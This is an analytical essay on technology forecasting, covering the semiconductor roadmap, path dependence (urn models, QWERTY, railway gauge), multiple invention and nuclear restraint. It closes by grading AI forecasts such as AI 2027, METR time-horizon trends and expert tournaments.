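For many years, one of the best reasons to expect Moore's law to continue was that the industry had put it on a schedule.

To make smaller transistors, a chip company needs new machines, chemicals and design software from many different suppliers, all ready at about the same time. A supplier that finishes two years early has no customers, and one that finishes late delays everyone else. In the early 1990s the American industry's trade association began publishing a roadmap setting out how small the features on a chip should be in each of the next fifteen years or so, and what every supplier would have to achieve by then. It also marked the problems that nobody knew how to solve, so that researchers could start on them early. By the end of the decade, companies from Europe and Asia had joined.

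The roadmap helped bring about the progress it forecast. Suppliers could invest in machines for 2001 because they expected customers to want them that year, and customers could plan for the same date. Competitors had the same schedule and tried to beat it. The 1994 edition gave 2001 as the date for 0.18-micrometre features, and chipmakers reached that size in 1999.

This makes Moore's law less useful as an example of how technology develops when left alone. It was regular partly because companies believed in it, spent money on it and coordinated their work. Aircraft makers had nothing similar for speed. Forecasters should check whether companies are planning around a smooth trend, because such a trend may last longer than one nobody plans around, but could also end quickly if the companies stop believing in it or can no longer afford it.

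Planning did not keep clock speeds on trend, however. For decades, engineers had been able to make transistors smaller and faster without making the chip hotter, because they could lower the voltage each time. In the early 2000s, they could not lower it much further without current leaking through the transistors. The 2001 roadmap still projected that chips would run at more than 10 gigahertz by 2010, but Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor in 2004, and most processors in 2010 ran at 3 or 4 gigahertz. The number of transistors on a chip kept growing, so a forecast's accuracy depended on whether it extrapolated transistor counts or clock speed, although the two trends had looked equally solid in 1995.

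The transistor trend also became harder to sustain. More than twenty companies could make the most advanced chips in 2001, but by about 2020 only three could. The last edition of the international roadmap came out in 2016.

### Lists of inventions

A cost curve doesn't show what people will do with a cheaper technology. Kahn and Wiener tried to predict such uses in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century.

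Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to rate the accuracy of each forecast on a five-point scale. They judged that about 45% had come true in time. Hines, a futurist who had worked with Albright, reviewed the same list and put the figure at 49%, with another 25% close.

Kahn and Wiener had been much more confident than that. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates, though they also said the book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, looked for further evidence of what they meant in a second list of "less likely" innovations, on which they would bet at even money, "give or take a factor of five". Those odds imply a chance of up to 83%, so they must have thought the first hundred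 even more likely. If they gave each of the hundred a 90% chance and 45 came true, their Brier score would be 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time.

About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications came true, but no more than about half did in any of the other eight fields, which included transport, health and materials. The panel rated the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and widespread use of computers in business among the best, and those of human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining among the worst.

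Albright's explanation is that by 1967 computers and communications equipment had been getting better and cheaper for some time, and kept doing so, so forecasters could predict uses that were still too expensive. The economist John Kay notes in *the future is not what it used to be* (1998) that someone in 1966 who extended the recent pace of progress in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than happened. They would have expected too little only in electronics. Extending trends therefore worked in the field where the trend continued, and Albright could identify that field because he was writing in 2002.

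The wording may also explain part of the gap, since "pervasive business use of computers" could come true in many ways, while hibernation for months requires one difficult discovery. Muehlhauser also notes that nobody asked other experts in 1967 to rate the same list, so it is hard to tell which successes were impressive. Karnofsky ran into this problem in Cold Takes when he compared the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. Their hit rates were similar, but Clarke's correct predictions seemed less impressive.

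Even when a technology is possible and affordable, people may not want it. Kay mentions automated grocery shops, which were feasible by 1998, but shoppers had shown little interest in them. Forecasters could not have learned this from trends in the cost of electronics.

### Trend-followers and domain experts

Futurists who apply one trend to everything have sometimes failed badly. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year, and would be adding more than a year every year within a decade. American life expectancy rose by about two years in total between 2000 and 2011. Kurzweil had been much more successful with computing, where he knew the technology and had a century of data. For life expectancy, he started from a figure that was too high and assumed the same kind of acceleration as in computing.

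People who know an industry well can do better. In May 1995, when few companies had a website, Bill Gates sent Microsoft's executives a memo called "The Internet Tidal Wave". He expected the internet to transform their business and saw that web browsers might make a customer's choice of operating system matter less. That is a prediction about a path, since it identifies who would gain, who would lose and how. But Gates began with a trend, writing that Microsoft had grown by betting on exponential improvements in computers and that communications networks were about to improve even faster.

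The memos that were right are easy to remember, but insiders have also been wrong. In 2007, Microsoft still employed many of the best-informed people in the industry, yet its chief executive, Steve Ballmer, said there was no chance of the iPhone getting any significant market share.

*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (2017) finds that the editors of MIT's *Technology Review* also had a poor record of choosing breakthroughs, and suggests that they paid too much attention to new science. It proposes following components that are already improving quickly, such as chips and lasers, and asking what they will soon make affordable. This is close to Albright's advice and to what Gates did. Forecasters would use the trend to estimate when something will become possible, and knowledge of the industry to judge whether anyone will build it.

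## Whether the path changes where technology ends up

A forecaster can ignore the path technology takes only if every likely path leads to the same endpoint. Two models of balls in urns show when that is true.

In a *Pólya urn*, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back along with another of the same colour. Suppose the urn starts with one red ball and one blue. If the first draw is red, the urn then holds two reds and a blue, so the next draw has a two in three chance of being red. A second red raises that chance to three in four. After three draws, the urn is equally likely to hold one, two, three or four reds. Over many draws, red's share settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. If the first two draws are red, though, red has a seven in eight chance of ending up with more than half.

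The physicists Tatiana and Paul Ehrenfest proposed a different model in 1907. An *Ehrenfest urn* has two halves, and at each step one ball, picked at random from all the balls in the urn, moves to the other half. If ten balls all start on the left, the first move has to take one to the right. The second move has a nine in ten chance of taking another, and if it does, the third has an eight in ten chance. The fuller half tends to lose balls because a random pick is more likely to come from it. With 100 balls that all start on the left, the average number still there is about 57 after 100 moves and 51 after 200. In the long run, between 40 and 60 balls are on the left about 96% of the time, wherever they started.

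In Lorenz's terms, the Ehrenfest urn is transitive and the Pólya urn is not. Someone who knows the rule of an Ehrenfest urn can predict its long-run state without watching any moves. To predict red's final share in a Pólya urn, they must see the early draws, but then the prediction is fairly easy. Once the urn holds 100 balls, 70 of them red, there is about a 95% chance that red's final share will be within nine percentage points of 70%. The total number of balls is predictable from the start because every draw adds one. A forecaster might therefore correctly predict how fast an industry will grow without knowing which product will dominate it.

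### Competing technologies

The economist Brian Arthur argued in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) that small events do not always average out, and that this might make accurate economic prediction impossible in some markets. He published the best-known version of his model in 1989.

*Path Dependence*, Puffert's survey of the subject, gives a numerical example of the model. Half of all buyers get 10 points of value from technology A and 8 from technology B, and the other half get the reverse. Each earlier purchase of a technology also adds a tenth of a point to its value for everyone, for instance because more people know how to repair it. Buyers arrive in random order, and each chooses the technology that is worth more to them at that moment.

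At first, buyers all follow their own tastes. But if A gets more than 20 sales ahead, its popularity outweighs the two-point difference in taste, and from then on everyone buys A, even people who would have preferred B. With equal numbers of each kind of buyer, one technology or the other gets this far ahead after 441 sales on average, and each is equally likely to win.

The result is much less random if one technology is more popular to begin with. Take any order of arrivals that ends with A winning and swap the two kinds of buyer throughout, and B wins instead. The original order contains n more buyers who prefer A than who prefer B, where n is the lead needed to win, so A's odds of winning are

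(p/q)ⁿ to 1

where p is the share of buyers who prefer A and q is the share who prefer B. Here n is 21. If 51% of buyers prefer A, it wins about 70% of the time. If 55% do, it wins more than 98% of the time, and a forecaster could predict the winner from a survey of tastes. But if each sale added a whole point instead of a tenth, a lead of three would be enough, and the same 55% majority would give A only a 65% chance. Luck therefore matters most when the rivals are closely matched or when a very small lead is enough to win.

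The model also shows why timing matters to anyone who wants to change the result. If buyers were evenly divided, a government that bought ten units of A at the start would raise A's chance of winning from 50% to 74%, but the same purchase would achieve nothing if B were already a thousand sales ahead.

Arthur used another numerical example to argue that a market can settle on the worse of two technologies. Technology A is worth 10 points to the first buyer and gains one point for every ten sales. Technology B is worth only 4 to the first buyer but gains three points for every ten sales. Everyone buys A, because nobody wants to be among the first users of B. After 90 sales A is worth 19 points, but B would have been worth 31 after the same number of sales. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that a company that owned B could sell it below cost to early buyers and make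 its profit later. That would work if the company knew how good B would become, but Puffert points out that people usually don't know this about a new technology.

### The QWERTY keyboard

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, gave the most famous example. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, arranged the keys of his typewriter to stop its metal typebars from jamming, and the Remington company began making it in 1873. By 1880 there were only about 5,000 of these machines in the United States. Rival makers sold other keyboards, including one that put the ten letters DHIATENSOR, enough to spell most English words, in one row.

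In the late 1880s, people began to learn touch typing, and they learned it on Remingtons. Offices wanted machines that trained typists could use, and new typists wanted to learn the keyboard that most offices had. Manufacturers could change their keyboards more cheaply than typists could retrain, so by about 1905 the main rival makers offered QWERTY too. David compared this to a version of the Pólya urn in which a colour's lead raises its chances so much that one colour eventually fills nearly all of the urn. He thought the industry had settled on the wrong keyboard. August Dvorak had patented a better one in the 1930s, and US Navy experiments had found that retraining typists to use it would pay for itself within ten days.

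Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, concluded that QWERTY was about as good as any alternative. In *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), they described finding a copy of a Navy study that compared QWERTY with Dvorak's keyboard at an organisation that promoted Dvorak's. In the study, typists who switched to Dvorak improved by 75%, while those given more training on QWERTY improved by 28%. But the study compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, and the average of the QWERTY group's first four tests with the average of its last four, which cut the QWERTY group's measured improvement by almost half or more. According to a professor who later tested the keyboards for the government, Dvorak had run the Navy experiment himself.

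Earle Strong, a professor, retrained ten government typists on Dvorak in the 1950s. They needed more than 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. After that, they improved more slowly than ten QWERTY typists who were also getting extra training. Liebowitz and Margolis found newspaper reports from the 1880s of very fast typists on other keyboards, so QWERTY had faced real competition.

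They were right about the Navy study, and probably right that switching would not have been worth the cost. But they did not show that QWERTY won because it was better. Puffert notes that they never addressed David's main explanation, that independent schools and manuals taught touch typing for QWERTY first. He also cites the ergonomics expert Donald Norman's estimate that QWERTY is about 10% less efficient than the alternatives.

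More recently, the economist Neil Kay, in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, calculated how often each keyboard layout would have made neighbouring typebars strike in succession, which is when they jammed. Typing *A Tale of Two Cities* on an 1896 Remington would have caused this about once every 860 words with QWERTY, once every 27 with Dvorak and once every 14 with an alphabetical keyboard. Kay concluded that QWERTY would have beaten Dvorak every time if history had been rerun on those machines.

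Yet Kay also found strong evidence of lock-in. Around 1900 manufacturers switched to a new mechanism that let typists see what they were typing. QWERTY didn't prevent jams on these machines, but manufacturers kept it because typists had already learned the layout, and typewriters jammed throughout the twentieth century. If he is right, QWERTY's victory depended on the path even though it was not luck. A forecaster in 1880 could have predicted the 1980 keyboard by studying a machine that would soon be obsolete, but not by asking which layout would suit typists in 1980.

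Railway gauge is a better example of luck. More than half of the world's railway routes have rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart because the engineer George Stephenson had worked on coal tramways of that width. Other lines copied his Liverpool and Manchester Railway, but his rivals for the contract to build it had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Puffert reports that many engineers today would prefer a wider gauge, but not enough to pay for the change. Another example is the side of the road on which people drive, which Guinnane and Wright (2023) mention in *Paul Allen David*, a memoir of the economist. Countries have chosen different sides, so nothing about cars can have determined the choice.

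A technology can stay locked in long after its costs become obvious. Britain used small, old-fashioned coal wagons until the middle of the twentieth century, although one later study estimated that modern ones would have cut railway operating costs by about 56%. The collieries owned many of the wagons, and the railways would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. Puffert notes that the wagons were replaced soon after the government nationalised coal and the railways. Lock-in can therefore end when one party gains the power to change the whole system at once.

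### Inventions that several people made

The history of invention offers evidence for the opposite view, that particular people and events make little difference. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both thought of natural selection. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton reported on 264 such cases, 179 with two discoverers and 51 with three. He thought these lists left many out, because scientists often abandon their work when they learn that someone else has finished first. Barnett and colleagues quote a passage in which he treats discoveries made only once as the exceptions that need explaining.

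In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to extract aluminium, by dissolving its oxide in a molten mineral and passing an electric current through the mixture. If Hall had never worked on the problem, the world would have had cheap aluminium at about the same time.

But the lists include only inventions that succeeded. They could not include an invention that was possible in 1886 but that nobody thought of until 1950, or that nobody has thought of yet. In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price offered a comparison that shows how many inventions might be missing. Suppose 1,000 blindfolded people each reach for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. On average, two people will reach for the same apple in about 184 cases and three people in about 61, a ratio of three to one, which is close to the ratio in Merton's list.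 Nobody will reach for about 368 of the apples.

But the missed apples are still on the tree. If another thousand people reach for the original apples, only about 135 will remain untouched, and after a third thousand people, only about 50. So the lists are fairly good evidence that people will eventually find most of what is within reach, but much weaker evidence that they will find it in a fixed order, because chance determines which apples go first.

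Inventors who work independently also usually share the same textbooks, tools and markets. The case of Hall and Héroult shows that a particular inventor may not matter, but it doesn't show that a civilisation with a different history would have made aluminium. Barnett and colleagues answer this by comparing societies that had no contact. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he met people whose ancestors had been separate from his for over 10,000 years, yet they too had irrigation, street grids, tax officials and the number zero. This is better evidence, though there are few such cases and the similarities are broad. The Aztecs had no iron tools, and the peoples who invented writing wrote on clay, papyrus, bamboo or bark. The societies developed similar abilities by different means and in different orders.

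### Nuclear weapons, nuclear power and cloning

If technologies arrive whatever anyone does, attempts to prevent them should fail. Whether past attempts have failed depends on whether they aimed to stop a technology from existing or to limit its use.

| | Does the capability exist? | Who uses it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes, since 1945 | Nine countries have them, and none has used one in war since 1945 |
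| Nuclear power | Yes, since the 1950s | About 30 countries, for roughly a tenth of the world's electricity |
| Human cloning | Only for early embryos, since about 2013 | A few laboratories, for research |

Barnett and colleagues say that countries built nuclear weapons despite efforts to limit them because nothing else is nearly as powerful. This explains why the weapons exist, but not why so few countries have them. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Many rich countries could have built them but chose to rely on an ally's weapons instead. South Africa built six and then dismantled them. Treaties, alliances and threats greatly affected which countries had nuclear weapons, even though they did not eliminate the technology.

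The use of nuclear power varies even between neighbours with the same knowledge. France gets about two thirds of its electricity from reactors, while Germany closed its last three in 2023. Having other fuels made it easier for countries to limit nuclear power, but rising costs would have slowed construction in many of them anyway, so its limited use was not entirely a choice. Which reactor design became dominant may also have depended on early events. Puffert describes research by Robin Cowan, who traced the dominant design to American submarines. The US government rushed it into civilian use during the Cold War, and engineers then knew so much more about it than about other designs that it remained the sensible one to build. Cowan thought another design might have been better if it had been developed as much, but none has been.

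Human cloning is the hardest case to interpret. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys by 2018, but there has been no confirmed birth of a cloned human. Many countries forbid it, but it would also be dangerous for the child, and people who want children nearly always have an easier way to have them. If one generation of restraint proves little, as Barnett and colleagues argue, then cloning also can't support their claim that restraint eventually fails.

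These three cases cannot show how often restraint works. They are famous because people built the technology or came close. If a government quietly stopped a weapon at an early stage, few historians would know to count it.

### Coarse and fine endpoints

Much of this disagreement goes away once forecasters say how detailed an endpoint they mean. A coarse endpoint includes only the existence of a capability, such as nuclear weapons or full automation. A fine endpoint also includes who controls it, which version people use, or what has become too expensive to change. For example, railways spread across the world, but a finer detail, the distance between the rails, depended on where George Stephenson had worked.

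Suppose a forecaster gives full automation a 90% chance this century, split equally among a world where one company controls most of the machines, one where a government does, and one where ownership is widespread. Then the leading company finds a way to keep its rivals from catching up. The forecaster might now give 70% to control by a company and 10% to each of the others, which leaves the chance of full automation at 90%. Someone who says the future is fixed and someone who says everything depends on the next few years could both accept these figures.

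However, even a coarsely described endpoint can depend on the path. A war could destroy the industries a technology needs. Whoever controls one technology might also be able to prevent the next, so a fine detail of one endpoint, such as who controls the technology, could determine whether a later endpoint is reached. Barnett and colleagues assume that nobody will have that much control for long.

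Forecasters can define an endpoint so broadly that the forecast is nearly certain to be right but almost useless. In 1800, "People will communicate over long distances" would have been an accurate forecast, but it would not have helped anyone choose between investing in canals and telegraphs.

### The abolition of slavery

It is harder to say which features of a society depend on its path, because nobody can rerun history. When Patel argued that British abolitionists had changed the world, Erdil replied that industrial economies would have abandoned slavery anyway.

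Erdil agreed that events a thousand years ago could affect which languages people speak today, which religions they follow and, to some extent, what they wear. But he thought economic conditions mostly determined what cities look like, how people spend their days and whether they keep slaves. He doubted that slavery would have lasted any longer if the Mongols had conquered more of the world and spread it everywhere. He thought people had always cared about equality, but that farming societies could suppress that preference and industrial wealth let people act on it.

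The evidence is mixed. The end of Russian serfdom supports Erdil's view. But the United States had about four million slaves in 1860, and buyers had been paying rising prices for them, evidently because they expected slavery to remain profitable. It took a war to free the slaves. Germany later ran a modern industrial economy with millions of forced labourers, and that ended because Germany lost a war.

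Historians also cannot compare many separate cases, as they can with writing or irrigation. Industry spread around the world from Britain at the same time as ideas about slavery, so the countries that industrialised and abolished slavery were not independent cases. The coarse prediction that rich societies will eventually ban slavery might be right, but the date was much less certain. If abolition had come fifty years later, millions more people would have lived and died as slaves.

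Patel also suggested that if wealth lets people act on values they already had, wealthy AIs might act on whatever values their developers gave them, which would make those early choices very important. Erdil accepted that some such effects were plausible, but doubted that people today have much influence over the features of the distant future they care about most.

### One endpoint, two decisions

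The details of an endpoint can affect a decision even if its broad outline is certain. In an invented example, a health ministry knows that AI will read every scan in the country's hospitals by 2040. In 2027 it has to choose between two systems. One costs £10 million a year but stores its results in a format only its maker can use. The other costs £12 million a year and uses an open format, so the hospitals could change supplier later.

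On one path, several suppliers compete and agree to read each other's files. On the other, most hospitals in the world adopt the closed format, and in 2032 its maker doubles the price for customers who can no longer leave. The ministry's total costs from 2027 to 2039 would be:

| | Suppliers compete | One supplier dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Closed format | £130 million | £210 million |
| Open format | £156 million | £156 million |

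The closed system saves £26 million if suppliers compete, but the open system saves £54 million if one dominates. The ministry should pay for the open format if it thinks the chance of one supplier dominating is more than 26/(26 + 54), or about a third. To estimate that chance, it needs to find out which systems other hospitals are buying now and how hard it would be for them to switch.

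## How trend, scenario and expert forecasts of AI have fared since 2021

Many forecasts about AI can now be checked. One of the oldest detailed forecasts is Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 looks like*. In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), an outside reader extracted 35 claims from its chapters on 2022 to 2024. The yearly tallies add up to 19 right, 9 ambiguous or partly right, and 7 wrong.

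The claims were less accurate for later years. The reviewer judged 7 of 9 right for 2022, 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. The estimate that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations was among the best. Predictions that AI hype would fade in 2024 and that new factories would ease the chip shortage were among the worst.

The technical claims were more accurate than the claims about society but tended to be too cautious. Kokotajlo predicted that an AI would play Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta's program Cicero was already beating most human players in 2022.

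One person did this scoring in about an hour, mostly by intuition, and changed several scores after showing a draft to Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo. Some of the claims are very vague, such as the prediction that hype would be building in 2022. A bigger problem is that in 2021 hardly anyone else wrote a year-by-year scenario of AI, and people still read Kokotajlo's because it did well. If twenty people had written one, the best one would probably look impressive even if they had all been guessing.

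### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* contains more numbers, and its authors have graded it. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared how fast each quantity had changed with how fast it changed in the scenario. They concluded in February 2026 that events were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace.

That average covers very different results. In the story, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, so the gain was less than a fifth of what was predicted. OpenAI's valuation took about six months to rise from $300 billion to $500 billion, compared with about two months in the story. But its revenue reached roughly $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

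The result also depends on the method of averaging. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first, which lowered their score. Averaging the 15 individual predictions directly would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They sensibly preferred categories because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, while most of their uncertainty was about what AI could do with a given amount of it.

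They also had to decide which curve to grade. METR's time horizons at 80% success were growing 1.04 times as fast as in a typical fast run of the group's 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the graph the group had shared at the time, which titotal had criticized. Someone who saw only that graph in 2025 could fairly use the lower figure.

By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the overall pace at 70% to 90%. Part of the rise may come from dropping some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores that had gone badly. But revenue was also well ahead of the story, in which the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) puts Anthropic's actual figure at around $65 billion.

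The story's political predictions were less accurate. It predicted that China's AI projects would merge by mid-2026, but as far as the group could tell, they had not. The biggest error was in predicting public attention to AI, although the group wondered whether it had picked a poor survey to measure this. The story also put its leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the top American companies were within about two months of each other.

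One of the scenario's claims about international competition was close. Chinese models were six months behind the best American ones in the scenario and about four months behind on one index. The two political forecasts that missed by the most required a government or the public to start behaving differently, while the forecasts for revenue and the Chinese lag only required things to continue roughly as they were. The bug-fixing benchmark doesn't fit this pattern, and only a few political forecasts had reached their predicted dates by August.

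Progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace is not a serious failure, because its authors mostly expected reality to be slower. When it came out, Scott Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten that readers treat it as roughly an 80th percentile scenario for speed.

In autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review, found events about a month behind the scenario's mid-2025 chapter, a more favorable assessment than the authors' own. It also noted that these predictions were the easiest to verify.

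Another long forecast, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, predicted human-level AI by 2027. A two-year scorecard, also titled *Situational Awareness*, rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction, that openly available models would fade, depended on what the leading companies' rivals did.

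### The time-horizon curve

In March 2025, the best models had a 50% time horizon of about an hour, and Kwa and colleagues had fitted a trend in which it doubled every seven months. At that rate, it would reach about 7 hours (2^(20/7)) by November 2026, 20 months later. That November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours, on newer and harder tasks. An increase from one hour to 27 is about 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. They estimated the current rate at one every 3.6 months.

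So growth had stayed exponential, but the rate had changed. Anyone who gave more weight to recent models could have predicted this in early 2025. The first doubling in *AI 2027*'s supplement took 4.5 months. If every doubling had taken that long, one hour in March 2025 would have become about 22 hours by November 2026. If each doubling had taken 10% less time than the one before, as in the version titotal criticised, one hour would have become about 48 hours. Steady exponential growth at the recent rate came closest, although the change of tasks makes this comparison rough.

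A horizon of one working month (167 hours) is about 2.6 doublings above 27 hours. At the new rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach it around September 2027, instead of between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

METR had already changed its set of tasks once, in January 2026. According to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, the new set raised the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 only from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, but cut the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. ErnestScribbler's check had found the growth rate steadier than the horizons, but it varied how long the tasks take people, not which tasks METR used. METR acknowledged in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that the trend was somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. It had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the times for the rest.

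*METR Time Horizons* estimated that growth had risen from threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, since a doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold a year.

Cotra's forecast for 2026 shows how hard it is to judge a trend when the test keeps changing. In January, her median forecast was a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. In March, Cotra decided her forecast had been much too low and guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by December,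 if anyone could measure it.

The 27 hours reported in November is close to her January median and far below her March guess. But the same models might have scored much higher on METR's old tasks, so raising her estimate in March may not have been a mistake.

Cotra also doubted that very long horizons would mean much. A person debugging one program for an hour has to keep all of it in mind, but a team can split a year-long project into parts. If AIs could reliably do two weeks of work and divide a large project among themselves, they might finish it even if none of them had a year-long horizon. She thought this probably wouldn't fully work, because somebody has to understand the project well enough to divide it.

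METR's curve may instead exaggerate what AI can do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons inferred from the curve with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own research work and 41 times as long as Google's. Those inferred from the *AI 2027* curve were 111 and 114 times as long.

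A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if horizons on real work were also doubling every 3.6 months, they would trail the curve by about a year and a half. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon had grown much more slowly than that between June and October 2026. Four months at one company is a short record, but it is a reason not to assume that horizons grow as fast on messy tasks as on tidy ones.

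### The AI Futures Project's models

When a model combines several growth rates, one bad estimate can make the whole forecast wrong. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published a model of when training a transformative AI would become affordable, with a median of 2050. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective by Scott Alexander, which found Cotra about right on the cost of computing and on companies' willingness to spend. But it found that algorithms had improved by about 200% a year, while her model assumed 30%. Over five years, those rates compound to a factor of 243 instead of 3.7.

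The AI Futures Project has revised its model several times. In April 2025, the model's median dates for the arrival of a superhuman coder were in 2027 and 2028. Lifland distrusted the model, so he gave a later median of 2030. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that helped write the supplement, gave 2032.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full automation of coding three to five years later. The group had recalculated how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The new estimate was lower, and this explained more of the change than new evidence did. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032.

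In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues moved these medians earlier, to mid-2028 and mid-2030, mainly because time horizons were growing faster than they had assumed. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. By August his median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030.

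In November, Lifland and colleagues all thought a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could replace a company's human researchers as well as its programmers, would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. In August, even Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

These shifts in the headline dates are large, but small compared with the uncertainty. In August, Lifland gave an 80% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive between June 2027 and October 2070, a wide range that his median alone does not show.

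### The speed-up the model missed

The November revision relied mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen people and studying internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

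The extra speed is 0.9 times the old rate, and 80% of that is 0.72. AI alone would therefore have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, the figure the AI Futures Project used. That figure could easily be wrong. When METR included other developers' models, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4, and the same calculation gives 1.3. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached its conclusions.

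In August, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November was less than 4% under the group's most aggressive model, which used Kokotajlo's estimates. The chance was low mainly because the model requires a lot of automation to produce a speed-up that large. Faster programming lets researchers set up experiments sooner, but they still need computing power to run them, and much of AI's progress comes from using more computing power.

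Suppose half of progress comes from better software and half from more computing power (a simplification of the group's model). If AI speeds up only the software half, that half has to go 2.4 times as fast for the total to go 1.7 times as fast:

0.5 × 2.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.7

In August, Kokotajlo thought AI was making programmers twice as fast, and that the gain was doubling every five months. At that rate, programmers would be about 2.5 times as fast by November. But because programming is only part of the work, software progress would still be well short of the 2.4-times speedup needed.

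To reach 1.7, AI would usually have to help choose the experiments too. In the simulated futures that reached 1.7 by November, AI could typically choose research directions about as well as an average researcher by September. Few simulations had AI this capable so early. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that even an Automated Coder would exist by January 2027.

The group considered several explanations for the miss but reached no firm conclusion. One possible cause is the December 2025 revision, which lowered the speed-up expected before full automation of coding. If METR's estimate is right, that change made this part of the forecast less accurate, even though the new model was more carefully built overall.

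The group estimates that a speed-up of 1.7 is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, in which progress reaches that speed in about April 2027. In February, the group had judged that AI was helping with research less than the scenario predicted. If the speed-up is really 1.3, that is probably still true. In the scenario, software research is 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, which makes total progress 1.45 times as fast under the half-and-half assumption.

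The group then kept only the simulations with a speed-up of 1.7 in November. Their median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. This is a normal way to update a model, but a speed-up that was unlikely under the model is also evidence against it. Suppose someone had been 80% confident in the model, and thought that a speed-up this large had a 4% chance if the model was sound and a 30% chance if it wasn't (the 80% and 30% are invented). Their confidence should then fall to 0.032/(0.032 + 0.06), or about 35%. The group also used simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

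### Experts and superforecasters

People who relied on judgement have mostly underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records on short-range questions). *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that the median date for "advanced AI" was 2060 among the superforecasters and 2046 among the nine AI specialists who answered. To count as advanced, an AI would have to pass a two-hour Turing test against hostile questioners, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems from job interviews and learn an old video game quickly.

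The forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence existed, and about 21% by 2050. Yet in a later survey that defined it differently, they gave only a 13% chance by 2070. They may not have had a settled view of when such AI would come.

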